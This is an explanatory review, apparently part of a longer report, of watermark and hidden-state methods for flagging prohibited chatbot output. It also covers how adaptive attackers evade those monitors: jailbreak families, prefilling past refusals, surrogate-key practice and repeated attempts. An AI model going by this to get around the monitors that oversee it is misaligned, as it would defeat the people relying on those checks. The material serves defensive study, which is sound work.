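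The model writes the confession after the answer, so a provider that wants to stop harmful text would have to hold back the whole answer until the confession was ready, and would also have to pay for the extra text. A person or another program would then have to read the confession and decide whether what it describes breaks the policy. The flag's probability is available at every token, so the provider can stop a response partway through. The provider can also adjust the probability threshold to suit the number of false alarms it can handle.

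## Text watermarks that appear only in prohibited content

A conditional text watermark stays in the wording, so anyone with the key can look for it after the text has left the provider's service. Gloaguen and colleagues designed it so that the developer of an open model could prove that another company's service was running that model. The developer sends the service questions from a chosen domain, such as questions in French, and tests the answers for the watermark. In an appendix, Gloaguen and colleagues tried harmful content as the domain, which makes the watermark a violation mark.

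### Training a model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself

In the ordinary red-green scheme, the software that samples the tokens adds δ to the green logits. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it with other software and get unmarked text. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore train the model to produce the pattern by itself. They build on watermark distillation, an earlier technique that trains a model to produce the pattern in everything it writes.

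They first make a frozen copy of the model, whose probabilities are *p*₀. The model in training has probabilities *p*. Each training step uses some text from the chosen domain and some from elsewhere. On the domain text, the first loss term is

M = Σ KL( RG(p₀(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)) ‖ p(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ), summed over positions t

where RG stands for the red-green rule, so RG(p₀) is what the frozen copy would predict with the watermark switched on. M penalises the model for writing domain text without the mark. On the other text, the second term is

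R = Σ max( p(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − p₀(v | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), 0 ), summed over positions t and tokens v

R penalises any token that has become more likely than it was in the original model. This penalty helps limit the spread of the watermark and protects the model's ordinary answers. Training minimises M + λR, where λ sets the balance between M and R.

Suppose the last word was "then", and the frozen copy gives "mix" a 40% chance, "combine" 30%, "stir" 20% and "blend" 10%. Only "blend" is green. Gloaguen and colleagues used δ = 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55, so the watermarked copy gives "blend" 86% and the other words 6%, 5% and 3%. If the sentence comes from instructions for making a poison, the model should learn the watermarked copy's probabilities. While the model still gives "blend" 10%, M is 1.58 at this position. If "blend" reaches 60% and the other words shrink in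 proportion, M falls to 0.16.

If the sentence comes from a cake recipe, the green list is the same, because it depends only on the key and the word "then". But the model should keep the original probabilities in the recipe. If "blend" rose to 30% and the other words lost a total of 20 percentage points, R would be 0.2.

The model has to distinguish the poison from the cake by context, because no separate classifier decides when to apply the mark. The training examples define where the domain ends. Training the French watermark took 2,500 steps and about 82 million tokens, and cost roughly $6 in rented computing.

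### Side effects inside and outside the domain

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether the mark spreads by training a 3-billion-parameter model to mark mathematics, then collecting 1,000 answers each on programming, medicine and general questions. They found no detectable mark in any of the three sets, even when they joined all the answers in a set into one long text. They had left R out of this training run, so the mark may stay in its domain fairly easily when the domains are this different. They did not test domains that are much more similar, such as toxicology lessons and instructions for a poisoning.

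The mark also depends partly on the prompt. When the researchers asked questions in French but induced the model to answer in English, the answers still carried a weaker version of the French watermark. In the same way, a harmless reply to a harmful request might carry a violation mark. In another test, they trained a model to mark only the text between an opening and a closing tag. If the conversation already contained marked text, the model kept weakly marking its output after the closing tag. A permitted answer that follows a prohibited one could therefore carry a faint mark.

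Quality falls inside the domain. GPT-5 mini scored the French answers of an 8-billion-parameter model at 6.90 out of 10 before training and 4.82 afterwards, while general answers fell only from 6.86 to 6.64. A lower δ would do less damage, but the detector would need more text. A provider may accept worse answers to prohibited requests, but it would mind if the watermark also appeared in the answer to a doctor's question about overdoses.

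A more serious concern is that a conditional watermark may weaken refusals, since it is active when the model responds to harmful requests. Verma and colleagues found that ordinary red-green watermarks can weaken refusals, and that larger models were no safer. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 98% of the time and "Sure" 2% of the time, and the key makes only "Sure" green. With δ = 4, the watermarked copy would begin with "Sure" 53% of the time. If training applies M from the first word of the reply, the model will learn to comply more often. The provider could avoid this by starting the mark a few words later or picking a key that favours refusals. Gloaguen and colleagues don't report how often their model refused before and after training.

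### The harmful-content experiment

For the test on harmful content, they trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a public set of harmful text. The model had ordinary safety training, so they used prefilling to get past its refusals. They gave it 300 harmful queries and generated 300 completions of 200 tokens each. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flagged 50% of the completions. It flagged less than 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

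The result is evidence that the mark can survive a failure of the model's refusals, which it must do to be useful as a monitor. But the evidence comes from one small model and one way of eliciting harmful text, and the detector missed half of the completions. The researchers didn't run a guard model on the same completions, so we don't know whether an ordinary classifier would have caught more. The ordinary instructions are also an easy test for false alarms, because few of them are close to a prohibited subject.

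A model this small can probably learn a strong watermark despite these misses. In a related experiment with identical watermark settings, the same model learned to mark its text whenever a special token appeared in the prompt, and the detector caught over 95% of 200-token news passages at the same false-positive rate. The detector may have missed harmful completions because they allowed less choice of wording than news does, or because the model often failed to treat them as harmful. Some of them may not have been harmful at all, since a model can return to refusing after a prefilled opening, and Gloaguen and colleagues don't report checking for this.

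The 50% figure also gives a rough idea of the mark's strength. In a 200-token text with a green share of 0.25, chance predicts 50 green tokens, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate (z = 2.33) requires about 64. Half of the completions reached that level, so the median completion was about 32% green.

### Finding harmful text outside the provider's systems

A conditional text watermark is part of the text itself, so an email service or a social network with access to the detector could check a message without knowing who wrote it or having any record of the conversation. Because the watermark is built into the model's weights, it would also appear in text from a released model running on someone's own computer, where the original developer has no logs and no monitor. The developer could not block such a text but could recognise it. The watermark would have to survive any changes the new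 owner makes to the model. Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether watermarks for other domains, mainly French, survive fine-tuning and quantization, but did not run these tests on the harmful-content watermark.

A conditional watermark could in principle show whether Claude wrote the fraudulent bank email or only translated a genuine notice, because the model should mark only the fraud. However, a fake notice and a genuine one may be almost identical. If the sender asks for "a polite notice asking customers to confirm their details", little in the request indicates that it is prohibited.

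Searching public text also requires a much stricter threshold, because nearly all of it is innocent. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, a text in which 32% of the tokens are green must be about 835 tokens long, or over 600 words, to have a 50% chance of being detected.

Investigators could get around this by pooling short messages that seem to come from the same campaign. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly join up to 1,000 answers before running their test to identify a model. Twenty different scam messages of 40 tokens each would give 800 tokens. Extra copies of the same message would add hardly any evidence, because the detector counts repeated token combinations only once.

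A provider might also want a separate key for each policy, so that the mark would identify which policy the text broke, such as the one on fraud or the one on weapons. In an experiment with special tokens as triggers, the 1-billion-parameter model learned up to four keys. With four keys, the average detection rate fell to 50% at a 1% false-positive rate, and some detectors also responded to text marked with another key.

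### A persuasive article and a code snippet

A 1,000-word article that uses invented evidence to persuade readers to refuse a vaccine would run to about 1,330 tokens, and most of its sentences could be worded in many ways. If 32% of its tokens are green, as in the typical completion in the harmful-content experiment, its z-score is about 6. On the bell-curve approximation, roughly one unmarked text in a billion would score that high, so the detector would easily find this article even among millions of others.

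At the same green share, a 60-token piece of code that records a victim's keystrokes scores only z = 1.3, a level that about one unmarked text in ten would reach. Code also usually leaves less choice of tokens than prose, because the next tokens are often forced once a bracket is open or a variable has been named. If 45 of the 60 tokens are forced, a quarter of those happen to be green, and nine of the 15 free tokens are green, the score is 1.6 and the detector misses the code. Even if all 15 free tokens are green, the score is 3.4. That passes a 1% threshold, but a threshold set at 3.4 would still produce about 400 false alarms in a million unmarked snippets.

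Experiments with ordinary watermarks support the same conclusion. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite existing texts while adding a watermark. Detection worked well on open-ended text such as books, but most methods worked poorly on code. To the researchers' surprise, smaller models did better than larger ones on code. This may be because larger models concentrate more probability on a single next token, which leaves less room for a watermark. If so, watermarking code could get harder as models improve.

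Watermarking constrained text can also introduce errors. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model to mark mathematics, its score on a test of school-level word problems fell from 61% to 56%. With the French watermark, the score was about 62%.

### Tagging phishing emails from released models

*Paladin* (Pang, Meng and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) proposes a comparable mark for released models. Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to tag phishing emails and nothing else. If criminals build a service on the model, the phishing emails it writes should carry the tag.

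In the simplest version, the model tags an email by inserting a zero-width space, an invisible character, after "Dear" or "Subject". A plain text search finds the tag instantly in an email of any length. But the tag has no secret key, and anyone who notices the character can delete it. Another version hides the tag in the choice of words. The detector then compares how probable the email is under the tagged model and under the original, which takes several hundred times longer than the text search. Its accuracy was close to 80%.

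Pang and colleagues tested three families of open models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5). With the invisible character and ordinary supervised training, they detected nearly all phishing emails and raised almost no false alarms, as long as the request contained the words "phishing email". When the request described such an email without those words, detection fell below 15% on every model, because the models had mostly learned to react to a phrase in the prompt.

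With a different training method, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, detection of the reworded requests ranged from 82% to 99% on Llama 3. But fewer than 20% of safe emails were classified correctly, so much of that success probably came from tagging nearly everything. On Qwen 2.5, the method detected at most 43% of the reworded requests.

Gloaguen and colleagues tried the harmful-content watermark only on openly harmful queries. Given the failures above, an obvious next test is to request the same prohibited text in innocent terms and see whether the mark still appears.

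Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor who knows about the tags can easily remove them with further training. The scheme therefore works only if criminals don't know that the model has the tags, which is hard to guarantee once a developer adopts a published method.

### Conditional marks in images

Image generators can also learn to add a watermark only under certain conditions, but the published designs use conditions other than harm. *SleeperMark* (2024) describes a model that hides a message in an image when the prompt contains a secret trigger, so that the owner can prove the model is theirs. In *Safe-SD* (Ma, Jia and colleagues, 2024), the prompt determines which of several watermarks goes into the image.

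The closest case to a safety monitor is *IdentityGuard* (Zhang, Xie and Chen, 2026), a system for models that a user has trained to draw a particular person. It trains the model to add a watermark whenever the prompt names that person. In the paper's tests, a decoder recovered 97.1% of the watermark's bits. If the prompt is prohibited, such as a request to show the person in jail, the model learns to ignore the prohibited part and draw an ordinary picture of the person. The watermark therefore identifies whose likeness the model used, and it appears in acceptable pictures.

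## Watermarks in a model's hidden states

A text watermark only works where the model can word something in several ways, and many prohibited outputs, such as short pieces of code, allow little variation. An activation watermark avoids this limit because its signal is a secret direction in the model's hidden states, not a pattern in the wording. Every token has a hidden state, even when only one token would fit, so the model could in principle give a full signal while writing a 60-token keystroke logger.

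Aremu and colleagues designed the method for providers who worry that attackers will practice evading a copy of the monitor. An attacker without the key can't reproduce the direction. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly released chat model with 7 billion parameters.

### Drawing a direction from the key

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and each one produces a hidden state of 3,584 numbers for every token. These numbers define an arrow in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The provider creates the secret direction, *w*, by starting a random number generator with the key and drawing 3,584 numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. The same key always gives the same direction.

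The monitor measures how closely a hidden state *h* points along *w* with the cosine similarity:

c = (h · w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

Here h · w is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖h‖ and ‖w‖ are the lengths of the two arrows. The value of c is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then c = 3/5 = 0.6.

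Before training, the similarity is close to zero for almost any hidden state, because the direction is random and unrelated to what the model has learned. The method can mark several layers, each with its own direction, and the monitor then adds up their similarities. Aremu and colleagues used one layer.

### Training the hidden states

The training data comes from BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts with harmful and harmless responses. A harmful response often starts with harmless text, so a guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, finds the first token that it doesn't classify as safe. Training applies to harmful responses only from that token onwards, and to harmless responses in full.

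For each response, training minimises one of two losses:

L = Σ ( KLₜ − λuₜcₜ ) if the response breaks the policy

L = Σ ( KLₜ + λuₜcₜ ) if it doesn't

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *t* is a token position, and the sum covers all positions to which training applies.
- cₜ is the cosine similarity at position *t*.
- uₜ is a weight that rises in a straight line from 0 at the first of these positions to 1 at the last.
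- λ sets the strength of the watermark.
- KLₜ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy of the original model and those of the model in training.

Suppose λ = 5, and a token halfway through the range has uₜ = 0.5, cₜ = 0.3 and KLₜ = 0.02. The token contributes 0.02 − 0.75 = −0.73 to the loss in a violating response and 0.02 + 0.75 = 0.77 in a permitted one. Training therefore rewards alignment with *w* in violating responses and penalizes it in permitted ones. The hidden states of permitted responses end up pointing away from *w*, which widens the gap between the two groups.

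The KL term discourages changes to the text, but a hidden state can move without changing the text much. The layers above the marked one convert the hidden state into token probabilities, and training can adjust those layers so that movement along *w* has little effect on their output.

As with the red flag token, the loss does not reward the model for writing harmful text. The KL term compares the model with its frozen copy, and the other term depends only on the hidden states.

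Aremu and colleagues describe the process as distilling a text-based monitor into the model, so errors in the labels can carry over to the watermark. If BeaverTails labels a dangerous answer as harmless, training pushes the model's hidden states away from the secret direction on that answer. If the guard model places the start of the harmful part too late in an answer, training skips some harmful tokens.

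The researchers went through the training data once, which took about four hours on a single graphics card.

### Scoring a response

Once the model is in service, the monitor computes the similarity at every token of a response and takes a weighted average:

T = Σ vₜcₜ / Σ vₜ

The weight vₜ is the token's place in the response divided by the number of tokens, so in a four-token response the weights are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The weights rise across the whole response because the monitor has no information about where any harmful part begins.

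Suppose the four similarities are −0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying each by its weight gives −0.05, 0, 0.225 and 0.5, which add up to 0.675. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.5, gives T = 0.27, compared with 0.15 for a plain average. Aremu and colleagues chose rising weights because harmful responses tend to become more explicit as they go on.

The weights instead lower the score if the harm comes first. With the same four similarities in reverse order, the weighted average is 0.03. In a long response, the second half gets about three-quarters of the total weight, so a few dangerous sentences followed by a long harmless ending may score low.

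Averaging also makes the score less sensitive to a single odd token. But the score describes the whole response, so it is better suited than the red flag token to reviewing finished responses and less suited to stopping a response partway through.

### Calibrating the threshold

The provider sets the threshold using permitted responses that it kept out of training. Each key needs its own threshold because the direction differs from key to key and the provider trains a separate model for each.

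Aremu and colleagues fixed each threshold before testing any attacks, which matters because choosing a threshold after seeing the attack scores could make the monitor look better than it is. However, they typically capped responses at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, so the false-positive rate may not hold for the longer responses that many services produce.

Although the monitor has a high AUROC, it misses many violations at a 1% false-positive rate because some jailbreaks produce harmful responses that score only about as high as the highest-scoring permitted ones.

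### Choosing the layer and the strength

Aremu and colleagues trained 72 versions of the model to find good settings. They tried three layers (6, 14 and 23), three learning rates, four values of λ from 1.5 to 7, and both rising and equal token weights. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights.

The best combination was layer 23, λ = 5 and the lowest learning rate. Rising weights consistently gave a higher AUROC than equal ones. The researchers suggest that later layers hold more of the text's meaning, which makes it easier to link the watermark to harmful content and not just to particular words.

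Higher learning rates moved the model's output further from the original and lowered its scores on tests of ability. They sometimes improved detection of two of the four jailbreak families, particularly in earlier layers, but worsened detection of harmful requests in other languages.

The researchers got the best results with the latest layer and the lowest learning rate they tried, so settings outside this range might work better. They compared the 72 versions on the same jailbreak families that they used for their main results. They report tuning λ on separate validation data, but if the jailbreak results influenced their choice of layer or learning rate, the main detection figures may be a little optimistic.

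### Other models and sizes

The researchers also tried the method on the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.98 across the four jailbreak families, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for the smaller model. The larger model did better on DeepInception, which wraps a harmful request in layers of fiction, and slightly worse on the other three. Its score on an instruction-following test stayed at 82%.

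They then used the same settings on two models from other developers, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, with the watermark about 80% of the way through the layers. On BeaverTails, their AUROC was within two points of the Qwen models'. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on something specific to Qwen. But the training data also came from BeaverTails, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the watermark would work on Llama or Mistral under a jailbreak. All four models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

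### The cost to ordinary answers

Aremu and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter model before and after training on seven standard tests. The scores after training are averages over ten random seeds:

| Test | What it measures | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 53.7% | 53.8% | +0.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across subjects | 43.0% | 42.7% | −0.3 |
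| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 64.8% | 64.2% | −0.6 |
| MATH-Hard | Competition mathematics | 49.6% | 48.3% | −1.3 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 76.5% | 75.1% | −1.4 |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 76.6% | 74.9% | −1.7 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 82.3% | 80.1% | −2.2 |

The gain on BBH is well within the variation between seeds, so it is probably due to chance. The loss on HumanEval is almost twice the standard deviation of 1.2 points, and an average over ten seeds is unlikely to fall that far by chance. Results on GSM8K varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The loss on that test might range from almost nothing to more than three points between training runs, so a provider could train several versions and keep the best.

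These losses affect people who use the model for permitted purposes. Training largely confines the conditional text watermark to its domain, but activation watermarking also changes permitted responses by pushing their hidden states away from the secret direction. This may be one reason the model's ordinary abilities get worse.

None of the seven tests measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. Training could change this rate, because in harmful examples the KL term applies only after the harmful part has begun. It doesn't cover the opening words, where a model usually either refuses or starts to comply. Harmless examples give some protection, since the KL term covers them from the first word and they may include refusals.

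### Testing a text found elsewhere

The fraudulent bank email would contain no activation watermark, because hidden states exist only while a model is running. The provider could feed the email to the watermarked model and compute a score. A high score would suggest that the email breaks the policy, but it would not show that the model wrote it. The model learned to react to harmful text from BeaverTails responses, which it did not write, so it would probably react in much the same way to a scam a person wrote.

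In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) use random directions for the opposite purpose of showing which model wrote a text. They add a random vector to the model's hidden states at every step of writing, which slightly changes its choice of words. To identify a text's source, they run the text through the original model and look for traces of the vector in its hidden states. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they could distinguish the texts of two variants made this way almost perfectly.

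That method needs the signal to survive in the wording, which may degrade the text. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) describes tests on Llama and Qwen models in which a signature was generally detectable only when the added vector also distorted the text. An activation watermark doesn't need to leave a trace in the text, so training can try to keep the wording unchanged.

### A separate direction for each policy

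With one direction, the monitor can report only that a response probably breaks the policy. To identify which rule it breaks, Aremu and colleagues propose giving each rule its own random direction. The monitor then computes a score for every direction and picks the rule whose direction scores highest.

This requires the directions to be different enough that alignment with one doesn't raise the score for another. In three dimensions, random directions would often be too similar, because the cosine similarity between two of them is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1. Values like 0.5 or −0.5 would be common.

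In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, their cosine similarity is typically around 1/√d, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For d = 3,584, this is 0.017, or an angle of about 89 degrees. A hidden state's similarity of 0.5 with the weapons direction would therefore typically change its similarity with the fraud direction by less than 0.01.

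There is also room for many more rules. Among 20 random directions, the closest pair would typically have a similarity of about 0.05. Among a million, the closest pair's similarity would be about 0.12, which is still an angle of 83 degrees. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) shows that the number of random directions that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

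A response might break two rules at once, for example by giving instructions for a fraud that uses malware. Its hidden states could then point partly in each rule's direction, with a similarity of up to 0.71 to both if the two directions are perpendicular. A monitor that reports only the highest score would identify just one of the violations, but the provider could detect both by setting a separate threshold for each direction.

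Teaching the model to tell the rules apart is the harder problem. If it can't distinguish advice on fraud from advice on marketing, giving them perpendicular directions won't help. When Ardoin and colleagues increased the number of variants that their classifier had to distinguish, its accuracy fell, though it stayed well above chance. Their vectors had so few non-zero entries that most pairs would have been exactly perpendicular, so a shortage of perpendicular directions can't explain the decline.

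### The test with 20 planted secrets

To test separate directions, Aremu and colleagues invented 20 people, each with a name, a date and place of birth, a short biography and a secret string similar to a password. They trained the model to memorise these details and assigned each person a direction. Whenever the model revealed a person's details, training aligned its hidden states with that person's direction. On other questions, training pushed the hidden states away from all 20 directions.

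The model had to learn new facts, so the researchers replaced the main method's KL term with the ordinary next-word training loss, which rewards the model for reproducing the example text. They also gave every token in a response the same weight, which the main method does not do.

The test set had 100 prompts for each person. Some asked for the information directly, while others used role play or hypothetical situations. When the model revealed a person's details, the highest of the 20 scores identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

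The researchers also tested each direction as a separate detector. They compared prompts about the direction's own person with 10,000 harmless BeaverTails prompts and 1,900 prompts about the other 19 people. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the detectors caught an average of about 80% of the prompts about their own person. That rate comes from the paper's detailed results, but its introduction gives 0.1%.

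A rate of one in 10,000 allows only about one false alarm among 11,900 prompts, so the estimate is rough. If a detector raises one false alarm in that sample, its true rate could be nearly five in 10,000 at 95% confidence. False alarms also add up across detectors, as they do with per-account keys. If all 20 detectors run at a rate of one in 10,000, a service with a million responses a day could see up to 2,000 false alarms a day. The researchers suggest calibrating a single threshold on the highest of the 20 scores.

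Most of the mistakes in identifying people probably came from weak signals rather than strong signals in the wrong direction. The highest score determines the name, even when all 20 scores are low. If all 2,000 test prompts led the model to reveal something, about 400 of the responses received the wrong name. But at the strict threshold, each detector could wrongly flag only about one prompt, or about 20 in total. A provider that applied this threshold before looking at the names would miss many disclosures but rarely choose the wrong name.

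This approach could help a provider detect when a model reveals specific information, such as a proprietary formula or a private address. For a short password, though, the provider could search each response for the exact string. A watermark would be more useful if the model disclosed the information in altered form, such as in translation or in code.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the method can identify which part of a usage policy a response breaks. Each planted secret belongs to one person with a distinctive name, and the same 20 people appear in training and testing. Policy violations have no distinctive names to identify their category, and the categories often overlap. Advice on poisons might fall under weapons, self-harm or ordinary medicine, and new violations may look unlike the training examples. BeaverTails already sorts its harmful responses into categories, so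 researchers could train one direction for each category and test the model on kinds of request that were not in the training data.

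## What keeping the detection key secret adds

A provider can look for signs of harm in a model's hidden states without a secret key by using an activation probe, a small classifier trained on those states. The case for a key depends on adaptive attackers, who choose their prompts to evade the monitor. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025) object that researchers have tested text watermarks only against attackers who don't know the watermarking method and therefore find only weak attacks. Two of the three also worked on the activation watermark, and its designers tested it against attackers who know everything except the key.

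### The argument for a key

The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone can copy a public monitor that never changes.
2. A misuser with a copy can check privately which harmful responses it misses.
3. Whatever gets past the copy will get past the original.
4. If the monitor depends on a secret key, the misuser can only build a copy with a different key, and getting past that copy is weak evidence of getting past the original.

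A misuser who can check for the watermark privately can practise elsewhere and may then succeed at the first attempt, leaving the provider with no flagged response to study.

*Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), which predates today's chatbots, describes a classifier that uses the same secret key in training and in operation. The attacker knows the training data and the classifier's design but not the key, which is meant to give the defender an information advantage.

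### Copying a public monitor

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, the two guard models in the activation-watermark tests, are free to download, so a misuser can easily get copies to practise against. The misuser also needs harmful responses for the copies to score. If the provider's model is open, the misuser can run it privately to generate them. If it is closed, the misuser can get its responses only through the provider's service, where the real monitor scores them too. The misuser could practise on a similar open model instead, but a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

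A fixed classifier always gives the same text the same score, so a response that gets past an exact copy will also get past the original. A prompt is less dependable because the model words its answer differently from one run to the next, and the new wording may score higher. This may be one reason practised attacks got past the keyless monitors most of the time but not always.

### Monitors that outsiders can't copy

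The argument is weaker when the provider keeps its classifier private. Anthropic uses private classifiers to block some harmful exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a public contest to break the first generation found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many harmful requests. So attackers can beat a private monitor without having a copy of it, though it took an organised effort to find one such strategy.

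*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation, which did better. The new system combines separate classifiers with probes on the model's hidden states, and has no watermark key. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an undefended model. An attack that extracted full answers to only seven would still count as a failure. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the research organisation FAR.AI also tried to break various versions of the system.

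These results don't include an evasion rate that we could compare with the activation watermark's, but they suggest that a monitor with secret weights can resist evasion well without a separate key. The activation watermark's designers acknowledge that leading commercial models may already get some of this benefit because their weights are unknown. They consider their method most useful where attackers can closely approximate the model, as with open models and widely accessible services.

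An attacker could still try to imitate a private classifier by sending it many examples and training a new classifier on its answers. Adding randomness to the classifier doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) discusses a classifier that adds random noise to its weights. Most of its answers are still correct, so an attacker who collects them gets good training data. A keyed monitor faces a similar problem, because its answers have to match the policy most of the time under any key, and an attacker can learn a lot about the policy without the key.

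Keeping the key secret also requires keeping the model's weights secret. Someone with the weights could probably estimate the secret direction well by running harmful and harmless text through the model and comparing the average hidden states. The threat model therefore excludes attackers who can read the hidden states, and a provider that publishes the watermarked model loses most of the protection.

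### Practising with the wrong key

To test the key's value, the researchers gave a simulated attacker a surrogate version of the watermarked model, which used a different key, and the surrogate's detector. They collected prompts that drew harmful responses from the surrogate without being detected, then tried them against a model with another key. At a 1% false-positive rate, 37% (±11 points) of the attacks escaped detection. Attacks practised in a similar way against the keyless monitors escaped 79% to 93% of the time.

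Prompts that the attacker developed with the wrong watermark key still escaped the real detector 37% of the time. With the right key, the rate would be much higher, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already escaped the detector used in the search. Keeping the key secret therefore helps, but it protects far less than keeping an encryption key secret, since decrypting a message with the wrong key produces nonsense.

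The evasion rate also depended on which two keys the researchers paired, ranging from 24% for the best pair to 59% for the worst. A provider draws one key and may keep it for months, so it could be stuck with an unlucky draw. To reduce this risk, it could draw several keys, train a model with each and keep the one that holds up best against surrogates, but an attacker's surrogate may have a key that the provider never tried.

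An attacker could also practise against several surrogates. If some harmful responses produce a weak signal under every key, a prompt that escapes many surrogates will probably escape the real monitor. The researchers tested 16 candidate prompts that had escaped four keys, and six (37.5%) escaped a fifth. That is almost the same rate as after practising on one key, but the sample is too small to show whether extra surrogates help. The 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 65%.

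That range is too wide to settle the question. Suppose half of the prompts have a 60% chance of escaping any given key and the other half have a 14% chance, for an average of 37%. Nearly all prompts that escape four keys will belong to the first group, so they will escape a fifth key about 60% of the time. The result from the 16 candidates fits both this case and one in which the extra surrogates are useless. Testing a few hundred candidates would distinguish the two cases.

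The researchers also developed attacks against Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model from another developer, and used them unchanged on the watermarked Qwen model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the reported success rates are far lower: 0.2% for DeepInception, 0.5% for an automated method called AutoDAN, 4.6% for a family called Jailbroken and 13.2% for requests in other languages.

These figures probably don't measure the share of harmful responses that the monitor missed. If it had missed only 0.2% of DeepInception's harmful responses, the other 99.8% would each have outscored at least 99% of permitted responses, and the AUROC would be about 0.99 or higher, but the reported AUROC is 0.95. The success rates most likely count every attempt, including those in which the Qwen model gave no harmful answer. In that case, much of the apparent protection comes from jailbreaks that failed on that model rather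 than from the watermark.

### Why 37% is not a worst case

When the researchers ran AutoDAN without adapting it to the monitor, the watermark missed 68% of the harmful responses at the same false-positive rate. The adaptive attack, which belongs to the same family, escaped detection only 37% of the time. An attacker who knows about the watermark can still use the ordinary attack, so if the two figures are comparable, a provider should plan for a miss rate of at least 68%.

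The evasion rates of 68% and 37% are probably not comparable. The 68% figure comes from prompts that had drawn harmful text from the original, unwatermarked model. The 37% figure comes from prompts that had drawn harmful text from a watermarked model and had also escaped its detector. This extra selection should, if anything, raise the evasion rate, because a prompt that escapes one key is more likely to escape others. Since the rate is lower, the two groups of prompts must differ in some other way.

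One possible explanation is that practising against a surrogate favours prompts that exploit the peculiarities of one key and don't work against another. The groups may also differ in their underlying requests or in how openly harmful the responses are. Chance is a less likely explanation. The published fractions for this attack are consistent with a sample of 168 harmful responses, and at that size the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The researchers could settle the question by running the ordinary and adaptive attacks on the same set of harmful requests and scoring both sets of responses with the same unseen keys.

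The comparison with the keyless monitors has a similar weakness. They missed roughly 75% to 90% of AutoDAN's harmful responses even when the attack ignored them, so giving the attacker a copy to practise on made little difference. Part of the gap between 37% and 79–93% may therefore reflect how well each monitor detects this kind of attack in general, rather than the effect of secrecy. There is better evidence for secrecy in the finding that prompts which had evaded one key's detector often failed to evade another's.

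The designers don't claim a proof. They tested particular attacks and say that a better one might reduce the detection rate.

### What repetition does

Many kinds of misuse take more than one response. If each of five harmful responses independently has a 37% chance of escaping detection, the chance that all five escape is 0.37⁵, or 0.7%. If each has a 68% chance, the chance that all five escape is 15%. A monitor that misses most individual violations could therefore still catch most people who repeatedly misuse the service.

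This assumes that the provider acts on a single flag, which would be harsh at a 1% false-positive rate, because someone who makes 100 permitted requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. If the provider waits for two flags before it reviews an account, a user who gets five harmful responses goes unnoticed 7% of the time when each response has a 37% chance of evading detection, and 49% of the time when that chance is 68%.

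Repetition helps someone misusing the model if one unflagged response is enough and flags have no consequences. At an evasion rate of 37%, at least one of five independent attempts goes unflagged 90% of the time, and at 68% this almost always happens. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, analyse this kind of persistence for image classifiers that make random choices each time they run. If such a classifier is right about an image with probability *p*, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *pᴺ*, so an attacker who keeps resubmitting the image will eventually get a mistake. When they fixed the random choices in advance, resubmitting the same image achieved nothing. A monitor with a fixed key likewise always gives the same score to the same response in the same conversation. But the model's wording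 varies between attempts, so the monitor can flag one response to a prompt and miss the next.

But the outcomes are unlikely to be independent, as with repeated attacks on the red flag token, because a misuser will reuse a prompt that works until the key changes. Suppose half of misusers have a prompt whose responses escape detection 60% of the time, and half have one whose responses escape 14% of the time. The average is still 37%, but the chance that all five responses escape rises from 0.7% to 3.9%. In the extreme case, 37% of misusers have a prompt that always works, so the chance stays at 37% for any number of responses. The choice of key can also raise the chance of escape. With the worst pair of keys, each response escapes 59% of the time, so five independent responses would all escape 7% of the time.

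The provider can also benefit from looking at related requests together. *Fraternal Twins* (2017), which compares attacks on watermarks with attacks on classifiers, points out that a cloud service can search a customer's queries for patterns that suggest attempted evasion. Twenty slightly different versions of one odd request may look suspicious even if no response scores above the threshold.

The experiments measure evasion one response at a time. A better test of a monitor would simulate whole accounts and count how many the provider catches before their users get what they want.

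### Feedback from blocks and bans

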